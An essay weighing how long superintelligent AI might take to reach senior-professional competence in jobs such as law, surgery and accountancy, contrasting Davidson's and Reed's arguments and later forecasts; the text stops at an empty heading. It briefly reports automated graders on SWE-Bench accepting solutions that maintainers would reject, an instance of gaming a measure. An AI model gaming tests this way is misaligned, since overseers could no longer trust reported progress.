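# How long superintelligent AI might lag behind senior professionals, job by job, and what could shorten the lag

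## What separates intelligence from senior professional competence

The competence gap is the time between the arrival of superintelligent AI and the arrival of AI that does a given job as well as a senior professional. Superintelligent AI means AI that clearly beats the best humans at general reasoning and research, whether or not it has practised the job. Senior-level competence means the performance employers expect of someone with roughly ten or more years in the job. The gap might be close to zero for work that consists mostly of reasoning over documents. It might be long for work that takes a human twenty years of cases, clients and mistakes to learn, but an AI might need very little of that experience.

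*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and a system that reliably does better in a tenth of the time. Such a system would by definition be a better surgeon than any human surgeon, so there would be no competence gap to measure. The question of a lag arises only under the narrower definition used here, which allows for an AI that reasons better than every living lawyer but has never met a client. Genewein and colleagues also say that AI progress may be jagged, with systems far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others.

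A separate delay, the diffusion gap, runs from the day AI can do a job to the day it actually does it. Suppose an AI could run a general medical practice as well as a doctor with fifteen years' experience, but the law let only licensed humans diagnose and prescribe. The competence gap for that job would have closed, but patients would keep seeing human doctors until legislators, insurers and hospitals changed their rules. The magazine The Argument gives another medical example in *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*: an AI that replaces the scheduler in a doctor's office does not necessarily speed up the privacy permissions the office needs to handle patients' files.

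The two gaps interact, though. An AI that is not allowed to treat patients cannot learn from treating them, so a licensing rule can lengthen the competence gap as well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises a commercial version of the problem, in which companies whose advantage lies in their own data may refuse to give it to an AI developer because the resulting AI could end up working for their competitors. Such a refusal can keep the AI from becoming good at the job.

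### What a brilliant new hire can and cannot read up on

An exceptionally gifted graduate joining a law firm might read a thousand pages a day and remember all of them. Within weeks, she would know the statutes, the rules of procedure, the leading cases, the firm's template contracts and every brief it has filed. All of this is codified knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) describes such knowledge as explicit rules and procedures that manuals, books and databases can easily transmit.

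The Argument describes a lawyer who is about to settle a trust case between siblings when the client decides to go to court. The lawyer has to rework the strategy, manage the client and keep track of billable hours, all at once. A graduate may know trust law better than anyone else at the firm, but not whether this client means it or will soon calm down, how the local judge treats families who could have settled, or what tone will keep the other side's lawyer negotiating. Her senior colleagues know these things because they have handled dozens of such disputes, though they would struggle to explain how they know. Know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down is called tacit knowledge.

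The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Ide quotes, observed that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up the rules of the craft, including those the master does not know he follows. The economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that no set of instructions is ever complete, so people need tacit knowledge even to use codified knowledge. In Ide's example from investment banking, filling in a financial model and verifying the documents for a deal are largely standard procedures. It takes judgment to pick the right model, notice an anomaly that the standard checks miss, and change the method when something unforeseen happens. Junior staff in law, medicine and finance learn that judgment by doing routine work next to someone who has it. Ide considers solitary trial and error an inefficient substitute, so the time senior people have available limits how quickly juniors can learn.

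Intelligence alone would surely get the graduate further than her classmates. She might need to watch three negotiations where they need thirty, and she could reconstruct a good deal from old transcripts. But some of what she lacks is information about particular people and places that nobody has written down, and thinking harder will not produce it. Genewein and colleagues also note a more general limit, a theoretical maximum on how efficiently any intelligent system can learn from data.

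### "Cognitive AGI" and "economic AGI"

In *Training AI will take longer than you think*, an October 2025 post on his blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones distinguishes clever AI from experienced AI. He uses "cognitive AGI" for AI that can reason and learn as well as a human, and "economic AGI" for AI that can do every job as well as a human. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that roughly matches a human across the board. Hugh-Jones expects progress from cognitive to economic AGI to be slow, with AI mastering one field of expertise after another, and he thinks this could hold even for an AI smarter than the smartest human.

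Hugh-Jones's reason is that tacit skills may not transfer between jobs, or even between workplaces in the same job. He says little is known about whether a good lawyer's skills would help an AI become a good doctor, whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would be useful in Bristol, or whether a trader's would be useful at a hedge fund with a different approach. He reasons from the example of people, who spend years specialising and do not switch easily. He also grants that text conveys some tacit knowledge, since anyone who reads an internet forum develops a feel for its culture.

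The weak point in Hugh-Jones's argument is the analogy with people. A lawyer who retrains as a doctor learns slowly partly because she has one body, a fallible memory and a limited number of hours in the day. Poor transfer between jobs also doesn't imply slow learning. Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess does badly at Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, can master both games. A superintelligent AI might likewise be useless at surgery on its first day and learn it quickly. Even if Hugh-Jones is wrong that the learning would be slow, he is right to distinguish intelligence from professional competence, because an AI able to learn any job would still have to learn it.

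### How an AI model learns

An AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the weights store what the model has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, it learns by predicting the next word. This stage resembles a graduate's book learning, but covers far more material than any graduate could study. Developers then refine the model. They may train it further on specialised material, such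 as a large collection of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results and penalised for bad ones.

In Hugh-Jones's example, next-word prediction teaches a model to complete "2 + 2 =" with 4 because many people have written that down, while reinforcement learning rewards 4 because it is right. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach things that nobody has written down, if attempts can be scored. Games are ideal for this because an AI can play potentially billions of rounds, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. A court trial, by contrast, happens once and takes months, and the verdict depends on much besides the lawyer.

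Developers usually freeze a model's weights once training ends, then release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a coding assistant that makes the same mistake in a customer's software after a hundred corrections. It improves when the developer collects feedback and trains a new version. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that a human hire grows more familiar with an employer's systems and may become an expert in them.

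A frozen model can still learn in context. It uses whatever is in its current input (instructions, documents, the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions) without any change to its weights. This input can be long. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, one older Google model could hold about two million tokens (the word fragments that models read), or roughly 25 novels.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doesn't think good notes can replace experience. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays for one session, writes notes for the next student and leaves. Patel argues that however long the queue, no notes will let the last student play proficiently on the first try. The saxophone is about the hardest case for notes, since playing it is a bodily skill. A tax accountant's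 notes would contain much more of what a successor needs. Patel concludes that AI will need continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, which he describes as yet to come. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that adjusts its weights to learn something new can overwrite what it had learned before.

AI has one large advantage over the graduate, which is that it can be copied. A model is a set of numbers in a computer, so a developer can run as many identical copies as its chips allow. Genewein and colleagues stress that a copy can include the model's memory as well as its code. Once one copy has become a specialist, thousands more can start work with the same expertise, whereas a law firm that wants another senior partner has to hire one or wait for a junior lawyer to gain the experience.

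However, copies in different places do not automatically learn from one another. A thousand copies in a thousand law firms handle different cases, and with frozen weights, each copy's lessons stay in its own notes. To pool this experience, a developer has to gather the lessons and give them to every copy. Patel thinks merging many users' weight updates into the main model may be technically harder than updating the weights for one user.

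### Three waits

Forethought splits the problem of learning real-world jobs into how much real-world data AI companies can get and how efficiently AI can learn from it. These correspond to a wait for experience and a wait for learning. We should add a wait for outcomes, because the results of many professional decisions become clear only much later.

The wait for experience lasts until the AI has access to enough relevant cases, whether by working, watching people work or practising in a simulation. The cases must be varied. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says that people do a hundred things a day that require judgment and context learned on the job, and that these change daily even for the same person. Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), considers experience the most important factor. He argues that an AI that improved itself in isolation would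 get better at tests but not at real-world tasks, so its skill outside AI research would depend largely on deployment and data collection.

How long learning takes depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Learners also have to wait for outcomes, and that wait depends on feedback delay, the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right.

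Some invented numbers show why it helps to keep the waits apart. Say a trial lawyer becomes senior after 100 trials, at five a year, and each verdict arrives two years after she takes the case. A thousand copies of an AI, working at her pace, would take on 5,000 cases a year and reach 100 in about a week. The verdicts would still arrive two years later. If N is the number of cases the AI needs, r the number each copy takes per year, C the number of copies and D the feedback delay, then the time required is roughly

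N / (r × C) + D

plus whatever time the training itself takes. More copies shrink the first term. Better sample efficiency shrinks it too, by lowering N. Neither does anything to D. Worse, some lessons build on earlier ones, so that the AI has to see how one round of decisions turned out before it can make the next round sensibly. Then D counts once per round, and five rounds would take ten years.

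Court archives hold many cases whose outcomes are already known, so an AI can study those without waiting for new results. But when a lawyer settled a case, the archive records what happened after the settlement, not what a jury would have done. Genewein and colleagues also caution that observing someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning how to make them.

### Eight jobs, and why the evidence is indirect

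The waits weigh very differently on different kinds of work, as eight jobs show.

| Job | Something practice adds to the books | When the result of a decision shows |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | How one company's old code really behaves | Minutes for a failed test, years for a poor design |
| Tax accountant | Which grey areas the tax office challenges | Months or years, if an audit comes at all |
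| Radiologist | How much healthy bodies vary | Days to months, after a biopsy or a later scan |
| Surgeon | The feel of tissue, and what to do when the anatomy is unusual | Seconds for bleeding, years for a recurrence |
| Trial lawyer | How to read witnesses, judges and juries | Months to years |
| Portfolio manager | How markets and clients behave in a panic | Years, and luck blurs the result |
| Chief executive | Whom to trust and when to overrule them | Years, often with no clear verdict |
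| Electrician | What earlier workers left behind the walls | Minutes for a dead circuit, years for a loose connection |

Surgeons and electricians also need hands. An AI that takes over their work has to gain experience through a robot's body or from recordings of people doing the work, and superior reasoning doesn't provide the robot or the recordings.

No one has yet observed a superintelligent AI in any of these jobs, so the competence gap has not been measured. Present AI already does remarkable research, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues cite, but it does not beat the best humans at reasoning and research in general. Tests of present AI on professional work indicate how much of a job is left to learn after the reading, and so how much experience an AI would have to wait for. Experiments with small amounts of data provide evidence about the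 wait for learning, though they use present-day systems that are often small. Simulators, workplace recordings and deployed fleets of machines provide evidence mainly about the wait for experience. Forecasts combine all three waits into a single date.

Studies of human experts are relevant to the lag in every job, but they are easy to misread. A surgeon's fifteen years of experience include sleep, holidays, and months when no patient with a rare condition came in. Fifteen years is how long a human career takes to provide that experience, which may be far longer than an AI would need to absorb it.

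## The theoretical case for a short gap and for a long one

A superintelligent AI that could learn from as few examples as a person does, and watch a thousand people at work at once, might pick up most professions in months. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, argues for something like this in its September 2026 paper on data bottlenecks and in its podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, replies that even a very quick learner needs suitable material to learn from, which AI companies lack for most jobs. An older argument, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, implies that a great enough intelligence would hardly need examples.

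### Davidson's route to most jobs within a year

In the Forethought paper, Davidson divides future progress into three phases, which he expects to overlap. In the scaling phase, companies carry on much as they do now until AI matches humans at AI research, by which he means that a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI software ever faster inside data centres, without needing more hardware. In the last phase, broad deployment, AI becomes expert in thousands of jobs by learning from data about each one.

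The competence gap occurs in the deployment phase. Davidson doesn't expect the AI that emerges from the explosion to know how to do most jobs. Its training will have focused on AI research, on related subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and on general skills such as using a computer and keeping a long project on course. It will lack what he calls data coverage. For example, an AI company might have thousands of finished financial models but no step-by-step record of anyone building one.

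With today's methods, he says, an AI would need millions of worked examples of every job, and collecting them would take years or decades. But by then, AIs doing AI research would have invented a better learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a human does and can handle messy ones.

Davidson sees four ways AI could come to learn as efficiently as humans. The first is a better algorithm for training models from scratch. Humans prove that efficient learning is possible, but he is unsure about this route because it isn't clear how much more efficiently language models learn than they used to. The second is in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does and could improve a great deal. He thinks the AI would then have to keep its working notes as internal numerical states, known as neuralese, rather than as words, so that it could form new concepts on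 the job. Third, AI could make synthetic data, which is practice material generated from a small amount of real experience. Fourth, if today's neural networks turn out to be incapable of efficient learning, AI companies could run a huge parallel search for an alternative. He expects some mix of these to match or beat human efficiency.

After that, the AI only needs the data. Davidson thinks a thousand volunteers per job could supply centuries of experience by recording their work for a few months. Some skills are specific to one position, and to learn those the AI would have to shadow the person who holds it, which takes longer. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

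The one-year figure is Davidson's judgement rather than a result derived from estimates for particular jobs, and "most work" could leave out the tasks that make someone senior. The figure also depends on an explosion happening. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a large explosion of this kind a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. Davidson came to think an explosion moderately more likely after the evaluation organisation METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson 2026).

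Without an intelligence explosion, superintelligent AI would arrive later, but the competence gap might be smaller. Davidson notes that the second and third phases would then blur together. AI would spend years working in law firms and hospitals while it slowly grew more intelligent, so it might already have much of the experience it needed by the time it could reason better than everyone. A long gap is most likely if AI's intelligence grows much faster than its deployment.

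Davidson does expect data problems during the intelligence explosion. Today's AI understands the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, because it has read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no comparable body of material to learn from, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for that. He calls this a paradigm tax. He also expects it to be harder to produce data that is better than the best human work. He would be surprised if these slowdowns more than doubled the length of the explosion. They come before superintelligent AI arrives, so they don't directly lengthen the competence gap.

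The paradigm tax is still an important concession, since an AI that struggles with its own inventions because nobody has written about them would struggle in a new law firm for the same reason. Davidson's one-year guess therefore depends on the efficient learning algorithm arriving before the explosion ends. If the explosion produced brilliant AI researchers that needed as much data as today's models, the long wait for experience would remain.

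### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Davidson argues that sceptics confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it if they say that AI generalises poorly, so an AI developed on digital tasks will fail in a courtroom. A physicist can't practise medicine without training, but the brain that learned physics could have learned medicine. Likewise, a Transformer trained to predict text can't label pictures, yet engineers have used the same design for images, sound and robot control. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) adds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation. They first tuned reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models also turned out to be useful much more widely.

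The distinction is sound, and it defeats the simplest version of the sceptic's argument. However, Davidson's argument requires a learning algorithm that works in a new field with little data, and most of his examples don't show one. Transformers that label images learned from very large numbers of images. AlphaZero could move from chess to Go because both games have fixed rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly, conditions that no law firm can provide.

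The human brain is a much better example. It evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory, tax law or keyhole surgery with a few years' practice. But the brain first developed in a physical and social world, where objects were hard to handle and people hid their motives, and only later transferred to abstract work. An algorithm developed on digital tasks would have to transfer in roughly the opposite direction, from clean problems to messy ones. We can't tell from the brain's history whether that would be easy, though the use of Transformers in robots is some evidence that it might be.

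Davidson has another argument, which I find stronger than the analogies, so to speak, because it describes something companies could do.

 

AI companies can test whether a learning method carries over to unfamiliar work, whereas human learning evolved without being selected for jobs such as accountancy. Companies could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then measure how quickly it masters the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a badly designed government computer system, and finally try it on a few physical tasks. If the method failed, they would revise it and repeat the tests. A method that succeeded on several very different kinds of digital task would have a fair chance of succeeding on the next kind of task.

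### Reed's argument that the data does not exist

Reed sets out his case in *The Goodhart Singularity* as a chain of premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. For most things, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
3. Better sample efficiency doesn't help, because usually there is no relevant data to be efficient with.
4. Simulation and synthetic data can't fill the hole.
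5. So outside programming, AI will mostly get the data it needs for superintelligence by working throughout the economy.

He supports the first premise by pointing to how uneven AI's abilities are. AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, where one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure. He thinks nobody would need to work like this if intelligence carried over freely between tasks. The unevenness persisted into November 2026, when Patel remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Patel also observed that GPT-6 does practically everything far better than GPT-3 did, which suggests that practice doesn't explain all of the improvement.

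Reed supports the second and third premises by distinguishing text about a task from a record of the task. Code is both, which is why AI learned programming early. Most other work leaves behind descriptions, commentary and advice. He compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games, and doubts that perfectly predicting the text of a presidential biography would teach an AI to be president. Similarly, a surgical textbook describes an operation but leaves out the hundreds of small corrections a surgeon's hands make. Trial transcripts are closer to code because so much of a trial consists of words, though they don't show when a juror has stopped listening.

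In the formula N / (r × C) + D, r is the number of cases each copy gets per year. Reed claims that r is zero in most jobs until AI starts working in them. If r is zero, the wait is infinite, even if better sample efficiency greatly reduces N, the number of cases the AI needs.

But Reed conflates information that doesn't exist with information that models can't readily use. He writes that the data does not exist, then adds "at least not in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models. Nobody knows how customers will react to an unlaunched product, but many accountants know which deductions their local tax office challenges and haven't written it down. Someone could ask them, or record them at work. A more intelligent AI could also use forms of data that today's models can't. For example, a sufficiently intelligent AI that read chess commentary would work out the rules and start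 playing against itself.

Even if every premise of Reed's argument is true, it shows only that AI must be deployed in the economy before it masters most jobs. Once it is deployed, r rises above zero and Davidson's efficient learner becomes as valuable as he says. Reed's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a gap, but little evidence about whether it would last six months or fifteen years.

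### What markets reveal only by operating

Reed's fourth premise includes a point he calls Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, what they refuse and how much they pay. Their choices create that information, so a company can't collect it beforehand. An AI in a data centre could invent a thousand restaurants and simulate their customers, but the simulated customers would only have the tastes the AI had given them. Reed thinks someone has to open a restaurant to find out whether it is good.

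This matters a lot for a chief executive setting the price of a new product, and for a portfolio manager whose own trades move the market. It matters much less for an electrician or a radiologist, because demand doesn't affect whether a loose connection overheats or a patient has a tumour. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing for some jobs than as a claim about "most things".

### How little data might a great intelligence need?

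Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, Earth has received about four million bits, and the flickering stops for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers work out that the message is a picture of a five-dimensional world. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and people use them to work out most of that world's physics. Much later, they outwit the aliens who sent the pictures, who think slowly and are not very intelligent.

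In Yudkowsky's story, the humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the aliens stand for us. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as a hypothesis worth considering. He thinks Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently.

This argument has a mathematical basis. On average, one bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking one possibility out of N equally likely ones therefore takes at least log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million possibilities and 30 for a billion. A single photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates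 on each observation. Such a reasoner would need infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky says he would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to matching it.

Physics is also a favourable case for learning a lot from little evidence. As Yudkowsky says, the laws of our universe aren't very complicated, and they show up in every falling apple. Professional knowledge includes many separate facts that don't follow from a simple law: this judge dislikes long openings, that client panics in October, and the previous electrician ran a cable diagonally behind the kitchen wall. Each fact requires its own evidence. Yudkowsky himself accepts that you can't learn anything about a quantity from a bit that has exactly zero correlation with it.

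He and Reed both accept that nothing can be learned without relevant data, but they would disagree about how often there is none. A superintelligent AI that had read all of a judge's rulings would have some idea of how she treats families who could have settled, even if no one had ever described it, but it would have to look to find out where the cable runs.

A less noticed lesson of the story is that more thinking can't always replace new evidence. The best minds in a civilisation of geniuses study the first picture for ten years and still can't choose between two theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, settle the matter.

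### Limits to prediction

Some things can't be predicted from any practical amount of evidence. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton gives the example of forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, it becomes about a thousand times larger in 20 days, and halving the initial error adds only two days of useful forecast. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, and that people are already close to them.

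If he is right, superintelligence won't be able to predict next year's recession by reasoning alone. But that doesn't by itself create a competence gap, because an AI only has to match a senior professional, who faces the same limits. If nobody can forecast a share price, twenty years of practice don't teach a portfolio manager to do it, and the AI has nothing to catch up on. Similarly, an experienced owner can't know in advance whether a new restaurant like Reed's will succeed. But the owner remembers earlier openings, and the gap depends on how long an AI would take to acquire that memory or find a substitute for it.

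### Where the two sides actually differ

Davidson and Reed both expect AI to need real-world data before it can do most jobs. Transformer, which interviewed both, concluded that the wider dispute is mainly about when AI will transform the world, with one side expecting it to take months and the other years or decades. Three factual disagreements explain much of the difference.

People disagree about whether what professionals know can be recorded. Davidson thinks cameras, screen recordings and shadowing would capture enough. Reed gave Transformer the example of every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Even then, he suspects, gathering enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments,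 says recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current methods. That objection is weaker against the future AI Davidson describes, which is supposed to learn from messy data. Reed's objection is stronger, because even with such an AI, people would still have to do the work and wait to see how it turned out.

They also disagree about whether a learning algorithm built inside a data centre would work outside it. Reed asks how automated researchers could tell a good algorithm from a bad one without the varied set of real problems that evolution had. He notes that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

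Patel replies that some tests of learning ability are hard to game. Researchers could measure how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Reed had cited Patel as an ally in May, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel explains that he changed his mind over three months, largely after watching AI's progress in mathematics. With these tests, Patel answers Reed's question about how to compare algorithms, but not whether an AI that quickly learns video games would also quickly learn to deal with clients and juries.

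People who build AI take that possibility seriously. The journalist 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Patel, hosting a panel, asked three researchers to suppose that no superintelligence had appeared by 2036 and to give the most likely reason. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named a lasting gap between simulation and reality, in which AI excels on every benchmark but still fails to penetrate the real world.

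The remaining disagreement is about whether firms would share their data. Davidson says the winning sales pitch for business AI at present is a promise never to train on the customer's data. He thinks AI companies could change firms' minds by paying them more than their data could ever earn them, perhaps in shares. But he also gives an example in which such a deal might fail. Three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the holdout takes $4 of that because everybody needs what it has. An equal share of the $9 is only $3, so each company does better by holding out while the others sell, and the deal may never happen.

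Davidson finds exclusive deals more promising, in which an AI learns from one firm's data and works only for that firm. These are easier to agree on, but they give up much of the advantage of having many copies, because an AI confined to one law firm, for example, learns only from that firm's trials. He expects competition to reduce resistance, since a firm that refuses AI would fall behind rivals that use it. That seems likely for software companies, accountancy firms and investment funds. Public hospitals face less of this pressure, and Davidson accepts that legal barriers could cause significant delays in heavily regulated industries. Reed suggests that AI companies might avoid negotiating with existing firms by entering industries themselves, one at a time, which would be slow and expensive.

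### What argument alone cannot settle

We can't work out from these arguments how many cases an AI would need to become a senior trial lawyer. Davidson can show that an efficient learner is possible, since humans are efficient learners, and Reed can show that a learner needs something to learn from. The length of the gap depends on quantities that neither can deduce: how efficiently the AI will learn, how much of that efficiency it will keep in a new job, and how much of each job leaves records it can learn from.

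Even the record of past progress can be interpreted in different ways. Patel describes a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Reed thinks findings like this suggest that AI companies have a poor record of inventing efficient learners. Patel is more hopeful, because most of the gains in data came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers could produce without being experts in anything else. Davidson also thinks better data may account for a large part of the efficiency gains that forecasters credit to algorithms.

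Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run few experiments at the larger size, so they might overlook the learning algorithm they needed. Davidson guesses that the effect on an intelligence explosion is small because of how companies probably measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the relevant data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests to separate the contributions of data and algorithms, and trials that randomly assign computing budgets to researchers.

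## Forecasts and surveys that put dates on the gap

Most forecasters date only the start or the end of the competence gap, or something close to one of them. The AI Futures Project comes nearest to dating both, though for white-collar work as a whole rather than job by job.

### The AI Futures Project's two milestones

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Every author thinks the first will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

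They don't state the interval between the two, but their probabilities constrain it. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably beat them at AI research, so the second milestone shouldn't come before the first. If the first arrives before 2028, the chance that the second does too is therefore

P(second before 2028) / P(first before 2028)

The authors say only that the first milestone is "likely". If that means 80%, and the second has a 50% chance, then the chance of the second given the first is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%. Even if the first were certain, that chance would be 35–65%. In the cases counted here, both milestones would fall within 14 months of the forecast. The authors' simplest extrapolation puts the first in July or September 2027, which would leave less than six months for the second. So an author in the middle of the range seems to expect an interval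 of about a year or less, similar to Davidson's guess of one year.

For white-collar jobs, this interval probably overstates the competence gap. It may start too early, because AI might become able to replace AI researchers before it beats the best humans at reasoning in general. It also ends too late, because an employer looking for a senior tax accountant doesn't need the best one in the world. But "virtually all tasks" allows for exceptions, which could include the tasks that set senior trial lawyers apart. This argument also doesn't cover the manual work of surgeons and electricians, which isn't white-collar.

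The evidence behind the new dates is mostly about AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained points on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of those tests have clear goals and checkable results. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed. Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase puts AI-driven progress at about 1.7 times the historical rate, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, so outsiders can check the 1.9 estimate much better than the 80% guess.

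Faster progress on tests with checkable answers is a good reason to expect an automated AI researcher sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about how long that researcher would take to learn what a senior lawyer knows.

### Alexander's diffusion gap

Scott Alexander gives personal estimates of the diffusion gap in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He measures the gap from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which he calls AGI, to AI that actually does half of them. He sees a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He declines to give a 75% figure because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

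Alexander starts from the roughly 20 years the personal computer took to spread to most of the jobs where it was invaluable. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves that to about 10 years. The gap could be much shorter if AI can install itself and train the staff, since firms wouldn't have to hire specialists to do it. Almost all of the probability he gives to a gap longer than ten years comes from regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed even the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years.

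Alexander's dates for AGI are 2027 (25%), 2034 (50%) and 2045 (75%). He also forecasts a "superhuman gap", the time from AGI until AI clearly surpasses the most brilliant humans in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than one year, a 50% chance that it lasts less than four and a 75% chance that it lasts less than ten. In his order of events, AI can do most knowledge work before it is superintelligent. Taken literally, that makes the competence gap zero or negative for nine knowledge-work jobs in ten.

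Alexander defines AGI as AI *intelligent enough* to do the jobs, and he counts the time needed to "onboard/train it for specific use cases" as part of diffusion. An AI that was intelligent enough for trial law but still had to learn the local courts would already count as AGI. His diffusion gap therefore includes some of the competence gap, but he doesn't say how much. His medians also imply that AI will have been entering workplaces for about four years when superintelligence arrives. Davidson expects a smaller competence gap in that situation, because AI would have been gaining experience during those years.

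### A panel's date for matching top professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have very good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked its panel about a milestone close to senior-level competence. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as a commercially available AI system outperforming the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

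The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a central date of 2047.

The 2050 date doesn't account for the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

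The institute didn't ask when superintelligent AI would arrive, so the panel's 2050 date can't be converted into a gap. Subtracting the AI Futures Project's 2027 from it would give 23 years, but that number would mostly measure how much the two groups disagree about AI in general. The milestone also requires AI to match people in *every* non-physical occupation, so the hardest one sets the date. A panellist who expects AI to match chief executives in 2050 could expect it to match tax accountants in 2032.

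### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

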